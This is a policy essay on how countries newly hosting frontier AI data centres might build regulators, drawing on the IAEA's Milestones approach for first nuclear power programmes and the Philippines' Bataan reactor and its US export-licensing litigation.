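# Building regulators in countries that newly host frontier AI infrastructure: lessons from first-time nuclear power programmes

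## What it means to host frontier AI computing, and who controls it

The most capable AI models, often called frontier models, run on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in very large data centres. An AI campus is a site, or a linked group of sites, with enough of those chips to train frontier models or serve them to users. Engineers state its size in megawatts or gigawatts because electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate data centre at Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025, or more than 200 megawatts of computing. It classes a 100-megawatt site as large, but now too small for frontier training.

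The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, China 14 per cent and the European Union under 5 per cent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Since then, several countries that had very little have started to build. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans 5 gigawatts and that the first two buildings, totalling 200 megawatts, were complete by December 2026. The research group Epoch AI lists two of the company DayOne's sites in Malaysia in its database of large AI data centres, and puts one of them, at Nusajaya in the state of Johor, at 473 megawatts. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) names Microsoft and Google as the companies behind the country's next wave of building.

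Much of the rest exists only as announcements. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists gigawatt-scale plans totalling 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Together these come to almost 24 gigawatts, but plans of this kind can shrink, move or stall.

Nearly all of these projects depend on foreign chips, and many also have foreign operators and customers. The host country has to oversee machinery that it did not design and that few of its officials have worked with. Miller, Giraud-Reeves and colleagues (2025) find in *Parallel Visions, Shared Pressures* that many jurisdictions lack the regulatory and energy infrastructure for large data centres. Countries building their first nuclear power plant have faced a similar problem for decades.

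### The layers of control

Several organisations share control over an AI campus, and they can come from different countries. In the table, the supplier state is the country whose companies provide the chips and whose law controls their export.

| Layer | What its holder decides | Whose law bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power and water | Whether the site gets a plot, a grid connection and cooling water | Host state |
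| Building owner | Construction, physical protection, leases | Host state, and the owner's home state |
| Data centre operator | Who enters, which customers get service, what records exist | Host state, and the operator's home state |
| Chip owner | Where the chips go and who may rent them | Supplier state, host state, and the owner's home state |
| Tenant | What the chips compute | Host state, and the tenant's home state |
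| Model developer | Who may use the model, with what safeguards and updates | Mainly the developer's home state |

One company often holds several layers. A cloud provider such as Microsoft may operate the building and own the chips in it, and a tenant that trains its own model is also the developer.

The third column has two or three entries in most rows because states claim authority on more than one ground. The territorial principle of international law allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory, and the nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that the United States and China have both used such claims to pass laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored.

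*The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) describes a supercomputer that G42, an AI group from Abu Dhabi, has said it will build in India. Indian law governs the land, the power and the data of Indian users. The UAE can give orders to G42 because it is an Emirati company. If the chips are American designs, the United States decides whether they may go to India and on what terms. A French company that rented time on the machine would still be subject to French and European law. If the American terms barred a group of customers whom Indian law allowed, G42 would in practice have to turn them away to satisfy both governments. The strictest rule therefore applies, and the host country may have had no part in writing it.

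Phillips-Robins and colleagues draw the same lesson from a Microsoft data centre in Kenya. The host does not automatically control the models that a tenant trains there, it still needs foreign suppliers for the hardware, and any model on the site becomes outdated unless its developer keeps updating it. They nonetheless argue that hosting gives a government leverage that remote customers lack. The government can tax the operator, require local partners, insist that certain data stay in the country and send inspectors, and a company that has invested in a country is easier to bargain with than one that serves it from another continent. This argument is persuasive for tax and inspection, which depend on the physical site, but much weaker for the model itself, because a developer can withdraw a model over the network and leave the host with only the hardware.

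### How much foreign companies run

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure this dependence. In 2024 they searched 193 countries for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds, asking an AI search tool one standard question about each country and checking by hand everything they recorded. They found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, some running and some only planned, with a total investment of $360 billion. For each project they looked for the operator, defined as a company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it.

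The team weighted each project by its reported investment, because a simple count would give a small government server room the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the team used investment instead, assuming that spending tracks computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
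|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country's own companies, China aside | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of these sites, but they run the expensive ones, which account for about three-quarters of the money where the operator is known. Dependence on American hardware is even greater, since every AI project whose chips the team could identify used American designs.

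The paper also estimates how much of the world's computing the US government could try to reach. It starts with an industry figure of 54 per cent for the share on American soil and adds 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, for a total of 76 per cent. This total is best read as "most", because it combines an estimate of working capacity with a share of investment that includes unbuilt projects.

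The study has several other weaknesses, most of which the authors acknowledge. Over a third of the investment has no known operator. The authors started from a list of familiar providers, ten of them American, twelve Chinese and four from elsewhere, which probably made small local operators easier to miss. Bulk discounts and local building costs make investment a less accurate measure of computing capacity. Some states, especially China, under-report their projects. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the UAE announced its campus and just before gigawatt sites began to appear outside the United States. A legal claim over an operator also does not by itself give a state control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Even so, the finding that building a data centre in a country does not ensure that the country will run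 it seems sound, especially for expensive AI sites.

### What an export licence does

An export licence is permission from the supplier state to ship controlled goods. The exporter applies, naming the goods, the buyer, the destination and the intended use. Officials may grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it on conditions, such as requiring the buyer to guard the chips to a certain standard, deny some customers access to them, or get further permission before sending them on to a third country. For the most advanced AI chips, the supplier state is in practice the United States, whose Commerce Department issues the licences. Its rules also cover chips that factories in Taiwan make to American designs.

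The terms can extend well beyond the shipment. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Biden administration went further with its "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers of access to AI chips, partly by their security relationship with Washington. The Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025.

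The need for permission continues after a campus opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their financial model that operators replace the chips every four years, and computing equipment makes up the large majority of the capital cost. A host therefore needs the supplier state's goodwill again each time operators replace the most expensive part of the site. But American officials assess licences with American security in mind, so someone else has to assess whether the host's grid can carry the load or whether a nearby town will run short of water.

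### What a host could oversee

Physical security is the most visible issue. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. A regulator cannot prevent such attacks, but it can require backup power, blast-resistant construction or a safe distance between sites. Cyber security covers intrusion through the network or through staff who have passwords.

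Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A data centre that serves frontier models holds copies of their weights, so lax security in one country can harm people in many others.

A host could also make operators verify their customers and keep records of very large training runs, to learn who rents the computing power and for what. Richardson and colleagues take up an earlier proposal that operators keep records, check AI companies' promises, and enforce rules. Outsiders have few other ways to find out who is using a site. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images, partly by the cooling equipment around the buildings or on their roofs, but the images don't show whose model is running inside. A regulator would depend on the operator's records, and the operator of a costly site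 is often a foreign company that answers to its own government.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell the authorities promptly about a break-in, theft, serious misuse or major failure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to adopt common standards for it, but this is still a proposal. Without such a duty, a host may know little more than the public does. Six months after the strikes, reporters relied on updates on Amazon's own website to learn the condition of its damaged region.

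The load on the grid is easier to measure and can be enormous. Zanon (2026) notes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the Emirati campus, at full size, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand. Sudden changes in load matter as much as the total. Heyes recounts that in March 2025 several data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at once, and the surplus power forced operators to cut generation quickly.

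*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models the water use of a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia chips that draws 1.31 megawatts. In the UAE, the cluster would consume up to 34.3 million litres a year with evaporative cooling, compared with 0.57 million if the chips were immersed in cooling fluid. At the same rates, 200 megawatts of chips would need roughly 5 billion litres a year with evaporative cooling and under 90 million with immersion. These are rough figures for a hypothetical cluster, but the gap is so wide that the choice of cooling, which developers make before they build, matters more than any later water-saving measure. The paper also finds that most of the national AI strategies it discusses cover data and chip purchases in detail but include little or nothing on water or grid capacity.

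### What a regulator does, and why nuclear newcomers are of interest

A regulator is the public body that sets rules, grants or refuses licences, inspects, and enforces. For an AI campus, it might write a standard for guarding model weights, license only operators that meet it, send inspectors to check, and fine an operator or halt service for violations. Each step requires staff who understand the installation. The regulator also needs what nuclear specialists call effective independence, meaning the legal and practical ability to decide without undue pressure from ministries, the operator or the supplier.

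That pressure is easy to foresee, because developers want speed from a host more than anything else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, more than doubling its electricity price would. They rank the UAE first for speed, at about 22 months from approval to first operation, though this makes no allowance for the war with Iran. They warn that their estimates rest on contestable assumptions, but the direction is plausible, and it gives a ministry that is courting investors a strong reason to approve applications with little scrutiny. Developers' desire for speed also strengthens the case for a capable regulator. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government able to shorten its approvals has room to ask developers for something in return. An office that starts learning the subject only when the first application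 arrives cannot offer faster approvals in exchange.

Analysts of AI have often looked to nuclear institutions as models, mostly to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, lists safety standards, inspections, an emergency response system and information sharing as the functions that people hope to copy. He also stresses that the agency cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to its member states and the UN Security Council, and enforcement then depends on the great powers. A national regulator, by contrast, can shut a site within its own borders.

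Countries building their first nuclear power plant, known as newcomer countries, are the closer match for an AI host. Such a country typically buys its reactor from a foreign supplier, whose engineers know the design far better than any local official does. It has to create a regulator that can refuse the plant a licence, even while much of the government is impatient for the plant to open. Reactors and data centres can fail in very different ways, but their new regulators face much the same difficulties, and the IAEA has a staged method for preparing countries to handle them.

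## The IAEA's staged method for countries building a first nuclear plant

The IAEA first published its method, the Milestones approach, in 2007 to guide governments, utilities and regulators in countries considering a first nuclear power plant. It describes what a country should have in place at three points, called milestones, and divides the work into 19 subjects, called infrastructure issues. "Infrastructure" here means laws, institutions, money and trained people as well as ports and power lines. The current edition of the guide is *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024).

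The agency has revised the guide twice. The 2015 edition drew on the agency's first review missions to newcomer countries and on lessons from the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The 2007 text had concentrated on countries that would invite competing bids. Some governments were instead choosing one supplier at the outset and negotiating directly with its home government, so the 2015 edition covered that route too. The 2024 edition draws on 19 more missions and on the experience of two newcomers that followed the method and started their first reactors. In response to growing interest, it also adds an annex on small modular reactors (SMRs), standardised designs that may be quicker and cheaper to build.

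The guide binds nobody. The IAEA offers it as expert opinion and says plainly that it does not represent a consensus of member states.

### From first idea to working plant

The IAEA distinguishes a nuclear project, the construction of a plant, from a nuclear programme, which also includes the law, the regulator, the trained staff and the arrangements for waste. The project ends when the plant is built, but the rest of the programme has to last because a single plant commits a country for about 100 years. The milestones measure progress on the programme. A supplier with money and engineers can advance a project even when the country is making no progress on the rest of the programme.

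Phase 1 begins when a country starts to consider nuclear power and ends at Milestone 1, when the government is ready to make what the agency calls a knowledgeable commitment. Ministers should know the obligations, the costs and the alternatives before they decide. The IAEA's *Milestones Approach*, a short summary of the method, gives "why nuclear?" as the question for this phase.

The government forms a coordinating body, which the IAEA calls a nuclear energy programme implementing organization, or NEPIO. It should report to a senior minister or the head of government. Its members should come from the ministries, the main utilities, the grid operator and any existing regulator of radiation in hospitals and industry. Foreign consultants can do much of the work, but national officials should lead it and be able to judge the results.

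The NEPIO closes Phase 1 with a comprehensive report on all 19 issues. The report compares energy alternatives, identifies candidate sites and ways to pay for the plant, and outlines the future law and regulator. It must also acknowledge that a large release of radiation will remain possible and that the country would have to manage the consequences. The government may then decide against nuclear power, which is a valid result of Phase 1.

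Phase 2 begins when the country decides to go ahead and ends at Milestone 2, when it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract. Most of the institutions are created in this phase. Parliament passes a comprehensive nuclear law, the government sets up the regulator and names the owner/operator, and specialists study the preferred sites in detail. The NEPIO spends less time on studies and more on coordinating the other organisations.

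Phase 3 runs from bidding or contract talks to Milestone 3, when the country is ready to operate the plant. The owner/operator submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which explains why the design will be safe on that site. The regulator reviews it before granting a construction licence. Inspections, tests and an operating licence follow.

Newcomers commonly buy their first plant under a turnkey contract, in which the supplier designs, builds and hands over everything. The IAEA still wants the owner/operator to be a "knowledgeable customer" that knows what it needs and why, can specify it, can check the work as it proceeds, and understands the results. The supplier writes most of the safety report, but the owner/operator applies for the licences and must defend the safety case to the regulator. The regulator needs the same skills when it pays outside experts for analysis or inspections,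 since otherwise it cannot tell good advice from bad.

The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2021), an analysis of ten years of review missions, reports that the agency first expected each country to set up its NEPIO as an organisation with its own staff and budget. Most countries instead formed a steering committee whose members usually kept their existing jobs. The agency now accepts any arrangement in which the responsibilities are clear, but it has noticed that countries are more likely to get beyond Phase 1 when the committee includes everyone with real influence on the national decision.

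### The 19 issues

Each issue has a list of tasks for each phase, and a country reaches a milestone when it finishes that phase's tasks for all 19. The issues fall fairly naturally into five areas, although the IAEA numbers them without ranking or grouping them.

| Area | Issues | One thing the country has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and money | National position; management; funding and financing; stakeholder engagement | Who pays if construction runs late |
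| Law and protection | Nuclear safety; legal framework; safeguards; regulatory framework; radiation protection; emergency preparedness and response; nuclear security | Who can refuse the plant a licence |
| Location | Electrical grid; site and supporting facilities; environmental protection | Whether the grid can cope if the reactor suddenly stops |
| Fuel and waste | Nuclear fuel cycle; radioactive waste management | Where the spent fuel will go |
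| People and supply | Human resource development; industrial involvement; procurement | Which work local firms can do to nuclear standards |

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that assure other countries that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear security deals with theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts.

The issues affect one another. A small grid, for example, may rule out a large reactor. According to the IAEA, operators struggle to control a grid's frequency if more than 10 per cent of its capacity drops out at once. A country whose first reactor would exceed that share has to show through detailed studies that the grid could survive a sudden shutdown. Ruling out large reactors narrows the choice of suppliers, and therefore the choice of foreign regulators who know the design and can help the new regulator.

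### What the regulator needs at each milestone

The IAEA says that the law should make the regulator "functionally separate from, and effectively independent of" every body, including those within government, that promotes the nuclear industry or has interests that could unduly sway safety decisions. The law should also give the regulator the authority, technical competence and resources to do its job free from undue political, technical and economic influence. Independence requires competence because a regulator that cannot follow a safety analysis has to accept someone else's interpretation of it.

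The agency wants the regulator to take part in the NEPIO's coordination work while remaining free to make its own decisions. Its missions found that in some countries the drive for independence had left the regulator and the owner/operator barely communicating. But the agency's approach leaves a difficulty, because one of the NEPIO's functions is to maintain momentum. The regulator regularly meets officials whose job is to keep the programme moving. Even when the law separates the two bodies, a new regulator may find it awkward to be the only member of the group asking for more time.

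**Milestone 1.** The country needs a plan for a nuclear power regulator, covering its legal powers, funding and relation to other public bodies, but the regulator does not have to exist yet. The NEPIO should also have identified the regulator's senior managers, because they start work early in Phase 2. The agency suggests bringing a core group of future leaders into the NEPIO and moving them into the new organisations later. Some may benefit from a posting to a country that already has reactors.

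**Milestone 2.** The country has to meet much heavier demands at this stage, before it signs a contract. The regulator needs an organisation, a licensing process and a first set of rules, starting with those that could affect the choice of technology. Rules on safety management, site evaluation, design, manufacturing and construction also have to be ready in time for the bid documents or contract talks. Suppliers need them to price the plant, and a requirement added after signing is likely to cause a dispute over who pays for it.

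By the end of Phase 2, the regulator should have enough competent staff to approve sites, review and license designs, oversee construction and enforce the rules. It may still rely heavily on consultants, experienced foreign regulators and technical support organisations, which are expert bodies that do analysis or inspections for a regulator but don't make its decisions. It should already have a plan to reduce that dependence.

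**Milestone 3.** By now the regulator has licensed construction, inspected the work, approved the commissioning programme and issued an operating licence. During each of these jobs, it has to recruit and train people for the next. Its emergency staff must be ready before the fuel arrives on site. The IAEA accepts that the regulator may use outside help to oversee manufacturing and construction, which is specialised and temporary work. But the regulator needs its own inspection programme for the plant's working life, competent staff to run it, and plans for replacing them. The NEPIO should also check that the regulator's pay is comparable with that of the owner/operator, which will be trying to hire many of the same people.

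### Borrowing the supplier country's rules

A complete set of nuclear regulations is very long, and the IAEA does not expect a new regulator to write one from scratch. Many newcomers look for a design already licensed in the supplier's home country or another experienced country. A similar licensed plant can then serve as a reference plant, and the new regulator can learn from the body that reviewed it.

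The IAEA suggests that the regulator base its rules on IAEA safety standards and, if it wishes, add requirements from a country with long experience, in particular the supplier state. If the country is considering only one design, the regulator can develop its regulations from those of the supplier state. It may then finish its rules sooner. The supplier will already know the rules, and the two regulators can share what they learned from their safety assessments.

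The IAEA says that a regulator adopting foreign rules must fully understand them and be competent to apply them. It should adapt the rules to national requirements, make sure they incorporate the IAEA standards, and check the whole set for conflicts and gaps. *Resource requirements for nuclear power infrastructure development* (IAEA, 2022) states that the rules have to be neutral between technologies while several suppliers are still competing, and that even a regulator with good foreign models needs considerable effort to understand the reasons behind the rules.

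This is sensible advice for an office with few staff, but if the rules, the earlier safety review and much of the training all come from the supplier state, the new regulator has few independent grounds for doubting the supplier. It can most easily contribute independent judgement when reviewing the site, because a reference plant in another country cannot show how the design will cope with local earthquakes, floods or grid failures. The agency expects new regulators to examine site questions in detail even when they rely on the original review for the rest.

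### Time and cost

The IAEA estimates that it takes 10 to 15 years or more to go from first considering nuclear power to operating a plant. This estimate is based on experience with large plants, and the agency expects small modular reactors to take less time. Its 2022 study of resources cites ranges of one to three years for Phase 1, three to seven for Phase 2 and seven to ten for Phase 3. These add up to 11 to 20 years, so 10 years is optimistic for a large plant.

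Preparing the country costs about 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a contract for two 1,000-megawatt units. This mostly covers people and studies, and excludes hardware such as new power lines and site works. About 15 per cent of the spending falls in Phase 2 and over 80 per cent in Phase 3, with most of the Phase 3 money going to the owner/operator.

As an example of the cost, Bangladesh's contract for two somewhat larger units was priced at $12.65 billion. The shares below are based on the IAEA's estimate of the labour in each phase.

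| | Share | If preparation costs 5% of the contract | If it costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | about 2% | $13 million | $25 million |
| Phase 2 | about 15% | $95 million | $190 million |
| Phase 3 | about 83% | $525 million | $1,050 million |
| Total | 100% | $633 million | $1,265 million |

A group of experts produced the labour estimate by judging how many person-years each of more than 200 activities would take. The IAEA then checked their answers against information from newcomer countries and published figures from regulators. The total is just over 7,700 person-years, including about 2,400 for training staff to run the plant and almost 1,400 for the owner/operator's oversight of manufacturing and construction, which is needed even under a turnkey contract. At the Bangladeshi price, the total works out to between $82,000 and $164,000 per person-year, which is plausible for a mix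 of local salaries and foreign consultants.

The agency acknowledges weaknesses in the estimate. No country had kept records that matched the list of activities, so the checks were partial. The figures also assume steady progress over 17 years, with clear government commitment. Some programmes stall in a phase while waiting for a decision, and the total excludes the extra cost of that delay.

Nearly all of this spending comes before the plant earns anything, and the state generally has to fund it itself because the loans for the plant do not normally cover it. The owner/operator accounts for about three-quarters of the labour and the regulator for just under a fifth.

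But the regulator's work starts earlier. It needs almost twice as much labour in Phase 3 as in Phase 2, which implies roughly 500 person-years in Phase 2, or more than two-fifths of all labour in that phase. If those person-years cost about the same as the rest, having a regulator ready before the contract would cost $40 million to $80 million, based on the Bangladeshi example. That is well under 1 per cent of the plant's price, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason a government planning a multibillion-dollar contract sets up its regulator late.

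### How the reviews work

A country can assess its own progress or ask the IAEA to do so. Both assessments use the criteria in the IAEA's *Evaluation of the Status of National Nuclear Infrastructure Development*, which require evidence that the country has adequately completed the work of the current phase and has comprehensive, realistic plans for the next.

The agency's own review is the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, or INIR, which covers all 19 issues. The IAEA describes how a mission proceeds:

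1. The government sends a written request and says which phase it wants reviewed.
2. Eight to twelve months before the mission, the country prepares a report that evaluates its own progress on every issue. If the report needs a lot of improvement, the agency can send a support mission to help.
3. Five to eight months before the main mission, a smaller visit settles the terms of reference, the agenda and the team.
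4. A team of usually 8 to 11 people reads the documents, interviews officials and drafts its report with recommendations and suggestions. Members should have at least 15 years' experience.
5. The country turns the findings into an action plan, which also guides the help that the agency gives it. A follow-up mission checks progress 18 to 30 months after the main one.

The IAEA team that reviewed the Philippines' nuclear infrastructure included experts from Algeria, Morocco, Spain and the United Kingdom alongside agency staff (World Nuclear News, *IAEA team completes Philippines infrastructure review*). Between 2009 and April 2020 the agency carried out 30 review missions in 21 countries.

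Governments choose both the review and when to request it. Some ask early, when they know they have gaps and want help with a plan, while others wait until they have closed the gaps and want confirmation that they can move on. Reports on the same phase can therefore describe countries at very different points in their preparations.

INIR missions examine the whole national effort and, according to an interview in Nuclear Engineering International, are not regulatory reviews. The IAEA offers a separate review of the regulator itself, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. A team of mostly senior regulators from other countries then interviews its staff, watches some of its work and examines the safety law it works under. The team makes recommendations where the country falls short of a requirement and suggestions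 where it could do better, and records good practices. A follow-up mission comes later.

IRRS missions also take place at a country's invitation. In its mission reports, the IAEA warns against comparing countries by the number of recommendations, because the count does not measure the state of a regulator. The warning is justified, since a regulator that invites reviewers early and shows them everything could easily collect more recommendations than a weaker one that does neither.

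### Late regulators, slow programmes and paper compliance

The IAEA acknowledges that in some countries the regulator has lagged behind the rest of the nuclear programme. In several countries, its missions found the plant project moving ahead while the government struggled to pass the necessary laws, give the regulator enough staff and money, or write the regulations.

This is partly because legislation depends much more on politics than on effort. The 2022 resource study estimates that drafting a comprehensive nuclear law takes only about 10 person-years, but notes that passing and implementing it may take considerable time. Wilton Park's *Resourcing for nuclear development*, the announcement of a February 2025 meeting on new nuclear programmes, accordingly stresses the value of well-informed legislators. Meanwhile, a government that has already chosen its supplier can press ahead with the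 plant.

A government short of electricity may object that the method is too slow. A minister who starts Phase 1 today will probably have left office before the plant opens, and SMR suppliers promise shorter schedules. The agency answers that a milestone marks a set of finished tasks and does not set how fast a country should finish them. Its own time ranges partly support this. Phases 1 and 2 can take as little as four years together, while Phase 3, which includes construction, takes at least seven. A determined government could therefore shorten the preparation without skipping any of it.

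The agency also argues that rushing causes delays and extra costs later, because the necessary laws and institutions are missing. This is plausible, but the evidence is what missions observed, which is weaker than a comparison of build times in countries that did and did not prepare. The IAEA says that the faster schedules of small modular reactors may require regulators to learn and grow more quickly, a further challenge for bodies that already tend to fall behind.

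The objection that a country can satisfy the method on paper is harder to answer. The agency's own missions found that countries cited laws and decrees in their self-evaluations as proof that they had met conditions of every kind, and that some made claims without supporting facts. The IAEA replies that a law giving the regulator its duties cannot ensure that the regulator is ready to perform them. It accepts a statute as evidence only of the legal framework, and it also wants to see recruitment, training, a management system and published rules.

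Interviews and follow-up missions make bluffing harder, and a Phase 3 mission can also draw on other reviews, which look more closely at the regulator and the plant. But a team of about ten people has only a short time for each of 19 issues, and it relies mainly on documents and conversations. It can establish that a regulator has engineers, procedures and legal powers, but it cannot establish through interviews whether the regulator would use those powers against an impatient ministry.

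The IAEA both reviews countries' readiness for nuclear power and promotes its use, since its statute gives it the task of enlarging the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Its reports are frank about delays and gaps, which suggests that this does not silence the reviewers. A greater weakness is that the reviewers cannot stop a country from going ahead. A government can sign a contract before it reaches Milestone 2, or never ask for a review mission, and pressure to do otherwise has to come from lenders, suppliers or its own parliament.

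## The Philippines: a reactor built before an independent regulator existed

The Philippines finished building a nuclear power plant in the mid-1980s but has never loaded it with fuel. The plant is at Napot Point in Bataan province, on the main island of Luzon. Under the IAEA's method, a country should have a working regulator before it signs for a reactor. The Philippine government signed in 1974, but the country's Congress did not create an independent nuclear regulator until 2025.

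### The contract and the site

*Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981), an American court ruling published in Environmental Law Reporter, gives the fullest official account of the early years. In June 1974 the state-owned National Power Corporation undertook to buy a 620-megawatt plant from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. In January 1976 the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender that supports American exports, authorised more than $600 million in loans and guarantees. Construction began the same year. Westinghouse applied for its export licence in November 1976 and received it in May 1980, so builders worked for more than three years before the United States decided whether to allow the reactor's export.

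The site worried American officials. It lies in an earthquake zone, about 12 miles from what was then the US naval base at Subic Bay and 40 miles from Clark Air Force Base, and 32,000 American service members were stationed in the area. In January 1978 the State Department asked for time to study the site and alleged improprieties in the contract. Meanwhile, work at Napot Point continued with materials that needed no licence.

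The Philippines had a nuclear licensing law from 1968 and a licensing body, the Philippine Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC). *Blueprint for Disaster*, an account from the period in the activist magazine Science for the People, was therefore wrong to claim that the country had no nuclear regulation. But PAEC's licensing case on the plant has a 1977 case number, three years after the government picked the reactor and a year after construction began. By then, refusing a licence would have meant abandoning a financed project.

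According to the court ruling, the commission eased the State Department's concerns by calling on the IAEA and a special inquiry, the Puno Commission, but the dates make this doubtful. A Philippine judge who later cited the inquiry dated its 140-page report to 13 November 1979, after the US government had recommended both the reactor and its components for export. He treated the report as proof that the safety question was closed, while opponents of the plant have long cited the inquiry's criticism of the design.

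### What the United States reviewed before licensing the export

The American decision was mainly up to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses reactors inside the United States. A 1978 law on nuclear exports set the main conditions. The buyer had to accept IAEA safeguards, renounce any explosive use, guard the material properly, and get American consent before passing it on or reprocessing it. Under an older test, the NRC also could not license an export it judged "inimical" to national defence and security or to public health and safety. The parties disagreed about whose health and safety the law covered.

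*Westinghouse Electric Corp. v. Hendrie* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1979) records that Westinghouse sued the State Department and the NRC to force a decision on the reactor's export, and that ten days later the department promised to act within five weeks. The US government recommended the export on 28 September 1979.

The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), issued on 6 May, states that the commission would consider only the health, safety and environmental effects of reactor exports "that affect the territory of the United States or the global commons", meaning places such as the high seas and Antarctica. It would not consider even these effects for shipments of fuel or components.

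The five commissioners had divided over this. Richard Kennedy and Joseph Hendrie held that the agency had no jurisdiction over effects on the buying country's citizens, and that it could consider effects on the American bases but had good policy reasons not to. Victor Gilinsky agreed with the result because he thought safety depended mainly on how a plant was run, which the NRC could not judge from Washington. The chairman, John Ahearne, wanted a limited review of American interests in the Philippines. Only Peter Bradford argued for a much broader review. He wrote that since the United States would have little control once the plant was running, it should at least give advice beforehand on the site, the design and the Philippine regulatory programme. He would still have refused a licence on such grounds only in extraordinary cases.

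### What the appeals court held

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and other organisations, including the Philippine Movement for Environmental Protection, challenged the decision. On 30 March 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the licence. One of the three judges took no part, and the other two, Malcolm Wilkey and Spottswood Robinson, gave different reasons, so there was no majority opinion and the ruling's authority rests on the points where they agreed.

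| Where the effects fall | NRC, May 1980 | Judge Wilkey | Judge Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Must review; found no serious harm | Upheld | Upheld, but called the analysis cursory at best |
| Global commons | May review; relied on general studies | Upheld | Upheld the licence, but criticised how little the NRC had done |
| American bases in the Philippines | May review; chose not to | May review, but may also rely on the President's officials | Upheld the licence, with the same criticism |
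| The Philippines and its people | No jurisdiction | Need not review, but may, and may refuse a licence in "unusual circumstances" | Need not review; the NRC decides when a case calls for it |

The last row matters most to a buyer. The two judges agreed that American law did not require the NRC to examine health and safety effects in the buyer's country, but neither accepted the NRC's view that it had no power to do so. Most reports, then and since, have described this correctly. Multinational Monitor's *Philippines* (1981) described the agency as "not obliged" to examine an exported reactor's safety, and the abstract of a law journal article, *Nuclear power plant licensing*, states that the decision did not endanger future safety reviews of exports.

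The judges also disagreed about the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to write impact statements for major actions. Wilkey found that the Act did not cover nuclear exports whose effects fall only abroad. Robinson deferred to the agency because he thought the export law's deadlines might leave no time for an adequate statement. The case did not settle how far the Act applies overseas more generally.

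Wilkey argued that Congress, in passing the 1978 law, wanted foreign buyers to accept American rules against weapons and expected them to do so only if the United States was a quick and predictable supplier. Long safety reviews, he reasoned, would send buyers to less demanding suppliers. He added that a licence conditional on American safety standards would steer the buyer's choices almost as surely as a law passed to control them. The Philippine government had made a similar point in its brief, describing extensive review procedures under Philippine law and objecting to the United States substituting its own standards.

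Robinson found much of this unconvincing. The review would happen inside the United States, so he did not consider it extraterritorial. He pointed out that some of the people asking for the review were Filipinos, and that their government had reportedly suppressed opposition to the plant. He argued that good maintenance could not make up for a bad reactor design, and thought it "inherently wrong" that the only extensive technical evaluation had come from the State Department. He also observed that many buyer countries had nothing close to the NRC's expertise.

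Robinson is more persuasive on sovereignty, because a government that silences its own critics is a poor guide to what its citizens want from a foreign regulator. Gilinsky's point is harder to answer. A supplier's regulator can check drawings before shipment, but it cannot inspect the plant for the next forty years. The NRC offered information instead, signing an exchange agreement with the Philippine commission on 28 April 1980, eight days before its ruling. NRC testimony mentions similar agreements with regulators in eighteen countries. How useful such help is depends on the regulator receiving it.

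The supplier state's licence thus covered weapons, its own territory and its foreign policy, much as American licences for AI chips carry conditions that serve American security. The Philippine commission was left to judge whether the plant was safe for the people of Bataan.

### A regulator that advertised the plant

In June 1984 the National Power Corporation asked the commission to turn its construction permit into an operating licence. Opponents went to the Supreme Court, first to obtain public hearings and copies of the Westinghouse contracts, and then, in April 1985, to stop the commissioners from deciding on the licence. The court suspended the licensing proceedings in August. More than 33,000 people joined the public resistance to the plant that year, according to Greenpeace's *Civil society groups mark anniversary of Welgang Bayan against BNPP* (2026).

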